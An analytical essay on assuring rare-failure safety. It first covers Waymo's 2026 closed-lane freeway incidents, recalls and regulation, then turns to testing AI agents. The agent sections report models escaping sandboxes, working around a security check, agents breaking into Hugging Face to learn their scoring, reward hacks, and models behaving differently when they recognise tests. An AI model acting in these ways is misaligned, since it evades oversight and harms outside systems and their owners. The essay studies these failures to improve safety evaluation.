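The cars entered closed lanes again. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out the events of 5 November, when three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame.

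The next day, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 were holding traffic back, a maneuver called a traffic break. A Waymo tried to get past them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Freedom Bunker reports that several officers blocked it with their cars, and that the patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

Also on 6 November, Waymo changed its approved operating conditions so that the cars would meet fewer closed lanes, according to IT之家's *Waymo 召回近 4500 辆 Robotaxi 自动驾驶车辆，高速运营遭加州官方叫停*, a Chinese report based on Reuters. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that a road crew had closed with cones.

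| Measure | What followed |
|---|---|
| From 20 April: restriction, then better information about closures | Seven entries on 18 May |
| From 19 May: no freeway driving, then new software in June | Eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November |
| 6 November: narrower operating conditions | Three entries on 9 November |
| 11 November: California's ban, then a nationwide stop by Waymo | No driverless freeway service |

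The DMV banned driverless operation and testing on all California freeways on 11 November and announced this on 17 November. It called the service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective measures. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other cities, but continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To have the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

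On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns closed lanes, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on a remedy. For now, the cars stay off freeways. Waymo also narrowed the ODD as its first response to the flooded-road recall. The other recall filed on 19 November concerns hand signals. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily hid the officer. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

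Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It told Engadget that the recalls were "standard steps" in refining the technology as it expands to more complex surroundings (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

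The absence of injuries is only weak evidence that the danger was low. The two freeway recalls list 24 entries or incidents, none of which involved a collision. Even if they were independent, that result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision in as many as 12% of entries. Waymo's published crash record covers only surface streets, so these freeway events could not have affected it.

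The staged release limited the harm, since Waymo could stop driving on freeways while it carried on elsewhere. The weak point was Waymo's return to freeways within about six weeks of the May stop, because the evidence it had by then could not have been strong, for reasons that apply to any rare failure.

### How an ineffective fix can look successful

Waymo's count of new incidents starts on 1 October. If there were none between the return on 25 June and that date, that would be 98 days without an incident, which sounds like a convincing test of the new software.

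Before the stop in May, the service had run for about 180 days with 13 entries, or one every 14 days. If entries were independent, the chance of 98 days without one at that rate would be below one in 1,000, and the summer's record would be excellent evidence that the software had improved.

But the 13 entries fell on only three dates, and cars that make the same mistake on the same day have probably met the same closure or similar ones. Three occasions in 180 days is an average of one every 60 days. If the update changed nothing, the chance of 98 days without an entry would still be about 20%. The company would need about 180 days without an entry to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all.

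This calculation gives only a rough percentage because Waymo's list may be incomplete, the fleet changed in size, and the cars were off the freeways for part of the spring. Even so, counting the entries as 13 independent events would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

Counting days is also misleading because the number of lane closures changes with the season and each city's roadworks. A fault in handling school buses, for example, would seem to disappear every July, when schools are closed. Counting failures per closed lane or per stopped bus avoids this error, if the company can find out how many of each its cars have encountered.

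The company can stage closures on a test track instead of waiting for them. If the old software entered one closed lane in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 varied closures without an entry to show that the new software does better. Replaying the original 13 events is also necessary, but passing them proves little because the engineers used them to design the repair. The engineers could hold some events back for testing, but the events cover only three dates. If they design the repair using the Phoenix events and test it on the Bay Area events, they have a single test, and a failure there might have a different cause.

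Several causes can also produce what looks like one fault. The April cars passed signs on a ramp, the May cars drove between cones, and the car on Interstate 280 tried to pass moving police vehicles. If one cause accounts for half of the failures, a repair that removes 90% of the failures from that cause still leaves 55% of the total.

A repair can also create a hazard. Waymo's June update made a car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. If the software misclassifies cones stored on the shoulder as a closure, the car will slow down on an open freeway with traffic close behind. The team therefore also has to test the new version on ordinary freeways and count how often it brakes without reason.

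### Proposals for continuing certification

A certificate issued once soon goes out of date if developers keep changing the software and learning about the road. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2023) propose in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* that a regulator instead approve specific pairs of use and context, such as carrying passengers on dry city streets by day. The regulator would then add, change or remove pairs as evidence comes in.

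This matches the way robotaxi companies already expand, and it would have let a regulator withdraw permission for freeway driving without affecting the city service. The approach depends on choosing the pairs well. If "freeway driving" is one pair, evidence from open lanes can make up for missing evidence from closed ones. If the regulator separates every kind of closure in every kind of weather, the combinations multiply just as they do for the testers.

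The regulator could also make the safety performance indicators part of the licence. The company would report them regularly, and crossing a threshold would suspend the affected use until the company had explained why it happened. Because the suspension would be automatic, nobody could delay it to wait for more data. But the rule would also give the company a reason to set lenient thresholds or count fewer events, so someone independent would have to audit the thresholds and the counts.

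### Three ways to divide the proof

Regulators differ in how much they ask for before approval and how much they leave to supervision afterwards.

| | Before approval | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| California | Separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public service | Reports from companies and police, and restrictions on a fleet |
| United Kingdom | Authorisation of the vehicle under a national safety standard | A duty on the government to monitor, with powers to investigate, fine, suspend and withdraw |
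| UN draft regulation | Audit of the company's safety management, review of the safety case, and tests | Monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer |

California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to Freedom Bunker, they let the department place targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet and let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. The November order was a targeted restriction of this kind. It came five days after the incident on Interstate 280 and left city service running, whereas suspending the whole permit would have stopped it.

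The police powers address an older complaint that officers could not ticket cars without drivers. In September 2025, for example, officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket. Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025) describes a state law, due to take effect in July 2026, that lets officers report such violations to the DMV. A Teamsters union official compared the reports to "a courtesy note". Arizona and Texas already let officers cite the car's registered owner. For safety, the reports matter more than fines because they give the regulator a count of failures that does not come from the company.

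The federal government does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA acts on defects afterwards. The freeway and school-bus recalls were made under this system. It produces useful public documents, but a company can close a recall by installing an update before anyone outside the company has established that the update works. The recall query about school buses, for example, came a year after the remedy.

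The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires more of the proof of safety before release. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher bar than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. A named company must remain responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026, so there is no record yet of how the powers to suspend and withdraw authorisation work in practice.

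The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a binding regulation for automated lane keeping in 2020. Its working party on automated vehicles agreed a much broader draft in January 2026 and sent it to the full forum for a vote scheduled for June. Anyone who intends to rely on the draft will need to confirm the result and when each country starts applying it. Under the main UN agreement, countries recognise one another's approvals. This avoids repeated testing, but a failure on a road in one country may involve a vehicle approved in another, so the two authorities have to share reports quickly.

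All of these systems depend on evidence from the company, both before and after approval. They differ more in how quickly someone can act once a problem is known. California has shown that it can restrict a service within days, although by then Waymo had been through two earlier rounds of entries and restrictions.

### Saving lives sooner

Some uncertainty remains at every stage, and the public bears part of the risk while the company resolves it. The main argument for accepting this risk is that waiting also leads to deaths, because people keep driving in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report (Kalra and Groves, 2017), compared scenarios for introducing automated cars. In most of them, allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, and over decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of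 lives.

Their result depends on assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve. It also assumes that the cars really are 10% safer, which a company can't be sure of before launch. To account for this uncertainty, suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and a new car has a 90% chance of causing 20% fewer deaths than human drivers and a 10% chance of causing twice as many. After a year the authorities know which is true, and they withdraw the car if it is more dangerous.

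| Plan | Expected lives saved over five years | Extra deaths in the first year if the car is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 10% of driving at once | 80 | 100 |
| Replace 1% for a year, then 10% | 73 | 10 |

The cautious plan leads to about seven more deaths on average but makes the worst outcome ten times smaller. Reasonable people could choose either plan. A smaller first stage would reduce the worst outcome further, but the authorities would learn less from it. If the first stage covered 1% of driving, they would see about 8 deaths from a good car and 20 from a bad one, and could usually tell which they had. At 0.1%, they would see only about one or two deaths, too few to tell.

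The argument is weaker for freeways. Waymo's record on city streets makes it likely that its cars prevent injuries there, so people can estimate the harm a ban would do. Nobody has published a comparable crash rate for its cars on freeways. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, sees the freeway ban as a chance to improve a technology that is safer than human drivers overall, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). In the same report, Koopman welcomes the ban as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". He also points out that a lot of money depends on freeways, since robotaxis need them to serve airports.

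### Consent and unequal risk

Passengers choose to ride, although a passenger like Slade did not agree to test whether the software recognises a construction zone. Road workers have no choice about being exposed to these cars. They work a few metres from traffic and rely on cones to keep it away, so a car that ignores cones adds to the risk they already face, while most of the benefit goes to passengers and the company.

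A falling injury total can hide a rise in injuries to one group. Suppose a fleet reduces injuries in a region from 100 a year to 20, but injuries to road workers rise from one to three. Someone who considers only the total would approve, but a road worker would reasonably object, and so might anyone who thinks a company may not make one group less safe to make others safer. Separate figures for road workers, children near school buses and pedestrians would at least show when injuries to one of these groups rise.

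Individual consent can't be the standard, because nobody asks pedestrians before giving a 17-year-old a licence. Defenders of early release can fairly say that society already lets people learn on public roads, and that lessons from one mistake can improve every car in a fleet. The comparison is limited, though, because a novice's mistake affects one car, while a fault in an update can put seven cars into closed lanes in a day. Some hold that driverless cars should therefore meet a higher standard than people, among them Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

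Public decisions can partly replace individual consent if the people at risk have a say in them. California's record on this is mixed. When the state approved Waymo's expansion in 2024, Los Angeles's transport department asked for hearings on disputed facts. The regulator refused because it had found no material facts in dispute. Hearings would have taken time and might not have revealed the trouble with closed lanes. But the city's road agencies know how crews sign a closure, when they work and how often drivers ignore the cones, and a company planning its first freeway stage could use that knowledge before its cars encounter road crews.

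## Testing software agents that work on open networks

A software agent that works on open networks is usually a language model that can run commands, edit files and browse the web, sometimes for days at a time. A robotaxi company can take its cars off the freeway within a day, but if a software agent publishes a file or emails a customer, the company using it often can't undo that, because other people may already have read or copied the contents.

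### Where the comparison with vehicles holds

An agent's environment is open for much the same reasons as a self-driving car's. Websites change, other programs return unexpected errors, and people's replies depend on what the agent wrote to them. Agents also have opponents who adapt. Anyone can put text that looks like an instruction on a web page in the hope that an agent will follow it, which takes far less effort than blocking a road.

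| | Driverless car | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Streets, weather, other road users | Websites, other programs, people who respond |
| Limits on use | A written ODD | Permissions, if someone has set them |
| How an error spreads | Usually to whatever is near the car | To anyone on the network, in seconds |
| People who can step in | Passengers, remote staff, other road users | The user, or staff who watch a monitor |
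| Fallback | Pull over | Stop, and undo what can still be undone |

The comparison is weakest for the limits on use. A company could write something like an ODD for an agent that pays invoices, and a tester could work with it. It might allow the agent to read one mailbox, pay listed suppliers up to €500 and run for two hours, but not open outside websites. But developers sell general-purpose agents on the promise that the customer can choose the task, so they rarely write such limits. Permissions are only a partial substitute because they restrict what an agent can reach, not what it does there. An agent with full access to a mailbox can file an invoice or delete every message.

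Speed makes errors harder to contain. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 14,400 actions in eight hours, so if its user doesn't read the log until the next morning, any harm will have been done long before.

### What is easier than with vehicles

Testers can run a software agent thousands of times without a track, a driver or a crash dummy. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the non-profit AI evaluator METR, describes a procedure that runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. These could finish in a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks and people have to check suspicious results.

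Testers can also use copies of the real software. A copy of a database program behaves like the original because it is the same program, whereas a simulated road only approximates a real one. After each run, they restore the copy and start again. They can't copy the customers who reply to emails or the websites that belong to other companies, so they must imitate these or leave them out.

Repeating a test does not guarantee the same result. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Older models also cannot always be retested. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available or would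 have needed substantial changes to the software that connects them to tools.

### How far the tests reach

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the *time horizon*. Testers time skilled people on each task and fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent can work by itself.

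The measure stops working when agents can do nearly all the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take that long. If an agent reliably completed three of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Running each task 100 times would not narrow this range, because there would still be only five tasks.

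Longer tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

Even within its range, the horizon is less exact than it looks:

- A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. A figure of 16 hours could then mean 7 hours or 37.
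- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

A safety case also needs far more than 50% reliability. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours. On the type of curve METR uses, its odds of success are 16 hours divided by the length of the task. A 99% success rate would limit it to tasks of about ten minutes, and 99.9% to tasks of about one minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

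The horizon measures ability and provides little information about harm. An agent may finish a task in a way its user would have forbidden. METR's staff look for "reward hacks", runs in which an agent passes without doing the work as intended, and correct the scores. A safety assessor would also want to know how often agents that do the work as intended damage something in the process.

### Tidy tasks and real work

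METR's tasks are self-contained and have results that a program can check. Most real work is messier, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It expects time horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) also applies the measure to self-driving and to operating a computer, though with less robust data.

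In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models came "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. Longer tasks extend the range of the measurements, but people have to judge the open-ended ones, so those tests lose some of the speed that makes software easy to test.

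Data from inside companies show how large the gap can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of real research tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight. Fitting a curve like METR's to those two points gives a 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

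Some of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Messier work is a likely reason for the remaining factor of three or four. The results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) are consistent with this. Hong tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

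Naam concludes that people exaggerate how capable the systems are. But if tidy tests predict success on real tasks this badly, there is little reason to expect them to predict accidents there any better.

### When a model recognises the test

A test supports a prediction about real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, because its training data include descriptions of tests and because tests contain clues, such as invented company names or unusually neat files.

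Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one test and one real exchange, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better.

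A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently, but if it does, the test results can understate the rate of harm. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 1% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Testers then see harm in 0.1% of runs, a tenth of the true rate. If they instead saw no harm in 3,000 runs, the zero-failure rule would put the rate below about one in 1,000. But only the 300 runs that the agent did not recognise as tests would be informative, so the rate could be as high as one in 100. Running more tests of the same kind does not change this tenfold ratio.

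Testers can compare runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. This helps if the reasoning is a reliable guide, but a model may react to a clue that it is being tested without writing about it. Testers can also remove the clues they know of, but any they haven't noticed will remain. An agent may also mistake a live system for part of an exercise and attack it.

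### Test environments with a way out

Developers usually test agents in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep their actions from affecting outside systems. In 2026, some sandboxes turned out to be less closed than their operators believed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a model built to work for very long periods took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to report its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions, and after about an hour it got past the sandbox's restrictions and posted there.

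OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, and another company's model used the post's method while being tested. The result was harmless and even useful, but it shows that a quick correction achieves little once something is public.

In the other case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to an evaluation. A security check blocked it, and it worked around the check while reporting this in its messages to the user. A control that examined one action at a time could have allowed each step.

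The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation scored them. Because the agents had communicated, the 1,200 runs that testers had expected to be separate were in effect one large experiment.

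A sandbox's past record is poor evidence that it will contain a new model. OpenAI's earlier models had given up when they met similar restrictions, so those restrictions had looked adequate. A more persistent model searches the sandbox for a way out, much as a testing program searches for failures. If a sandbox has 20 possible routes out, each with an independent 1% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is about 18%, and a persistent agent has time to try them all.

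An assurance argument should therefore treat "the agent cannot reach outside systems" as a claim that needs evidence. Logs from equipment outside the sandbox are better evidence than the agent's own account. The operators also need a way to stop every run at once. The evaluation needs its own safety case before it starts, as a road test with a safety driver does.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

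A behaviour too rare to appear in a test can become common once millions of people use a model. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such behaviours. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model gives a particular bad answer, even if that probability is tiny, instead of only counting bad answers. Testers can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of the answer, or estimate it by asking the same question many times.

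They then use extreme value theory, as testers do with near misses on the road, to extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities to a larger number of queries. The invented figures below follow the kind of pattern they use, in which the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of different queries | Highest chance of a bad answer to any one query |
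|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 3 |

A tester who asked 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no bad answer. But the first two rows are enough to forecast that at least one query in a million will produce a bad answer about a third of the times it is asked. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Their examples of bad answers include help with dangerous chemistry and attempts by a model to gain power.

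This forecasting method improves on counting failures, but like the road tests it needs a sample that matches real use, and it can only forecast behaviours that someone has already named. Long agent tasks are also harder to forecast than single questions, because later steps depend on how websites and people responded to earlier ones. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, the forecast extrapolates from the wrong behaviour.

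### Replaying past use and releasing to a few people

Testers can make a test more realistic by rebuilding the files, tools and instructions from a real past task and letting the new version of the agent continue from there. This leaves fewer clues that the agent is being tested, and it keeps the untidiness that test designers tend to leave out.

OpenAI used both replay and limited release for its long-running model. During limited internal use, the model acted in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests. It had also found that its models' recall of instructions declined as a task went on, a weakness that a test of a few minutes could not have revealed, so it trained the model to keep following instructions during long tasks. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause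 a session and alert the user.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The low ratings therefore partly reflect luck, and an outside assessor might have rated these attempts differently.

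OpenAI gives no counts, so outsiders cannot calculate a detection rate. The replay also has the same weakness as retesting a car on the events its engineers used to design the repair. An agent may behave differently on each attempt. If it misbehaves in 30% of replays of one situation, a single replay has a 70% chance of missing the problem, while ten replays have a 97% chance of showing it at least once.

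On 20 July, OpenAI reported that it had observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards for several weeks after restoring limited access. On the same day, according to its later report on the attack, it found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face about a week earlier. The two reports are compatible, because the attack came from an evaluation and the 20 July report concerns internal use. But if a company can take a week to learn what its agents did, a lack of observed incidents is weaker evidence that none occurred. An assessor should ask how quickly the monitoring would detect a serious incident and whether anyone has tested this by staging one.

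### How often people step in

Many safety arguments for agents depend on a user who approves actions or interrupts the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports some of the few direct figures on this oversight, for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

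People seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, but more actions take effect before anyone has looked at them. The figures measure how often people stepped in, not how often they should have, so 9% could reflect careful supervision or an agent that often goes wrong.

OpenAI reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents completed without human help doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. The share ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A supervisor who waits for the agent to report a problem would miss these mistakes.

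Supervisors also have a growing amount of agent output to check. By October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily agent usage was worth $2,400 at list prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Nobody can read all of that output closely. Suppose a user gets 200 requests for approval a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A harmful request then arrives about every 50 working days, after the user has become used to clicking "yes" on thousands of harmless ones. Drivers lose attention in the same way when their car almost always steers correctly.

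Unlike car engineers, designers of software agents can delay the consequences of an action. An agent can hold a payment in a queue for an hour, or draft an email without sending it, so that a person has time to stop it. If only irreversible actions, such as publishing a file, require approval, the 200 daily requests fall to a number that someone might read. Stopping an agent can also cause damage. If it halts halfway through moving a customer database, the records may be split between two places, so testers should interrupt it at many points and check what state it leaves behind.
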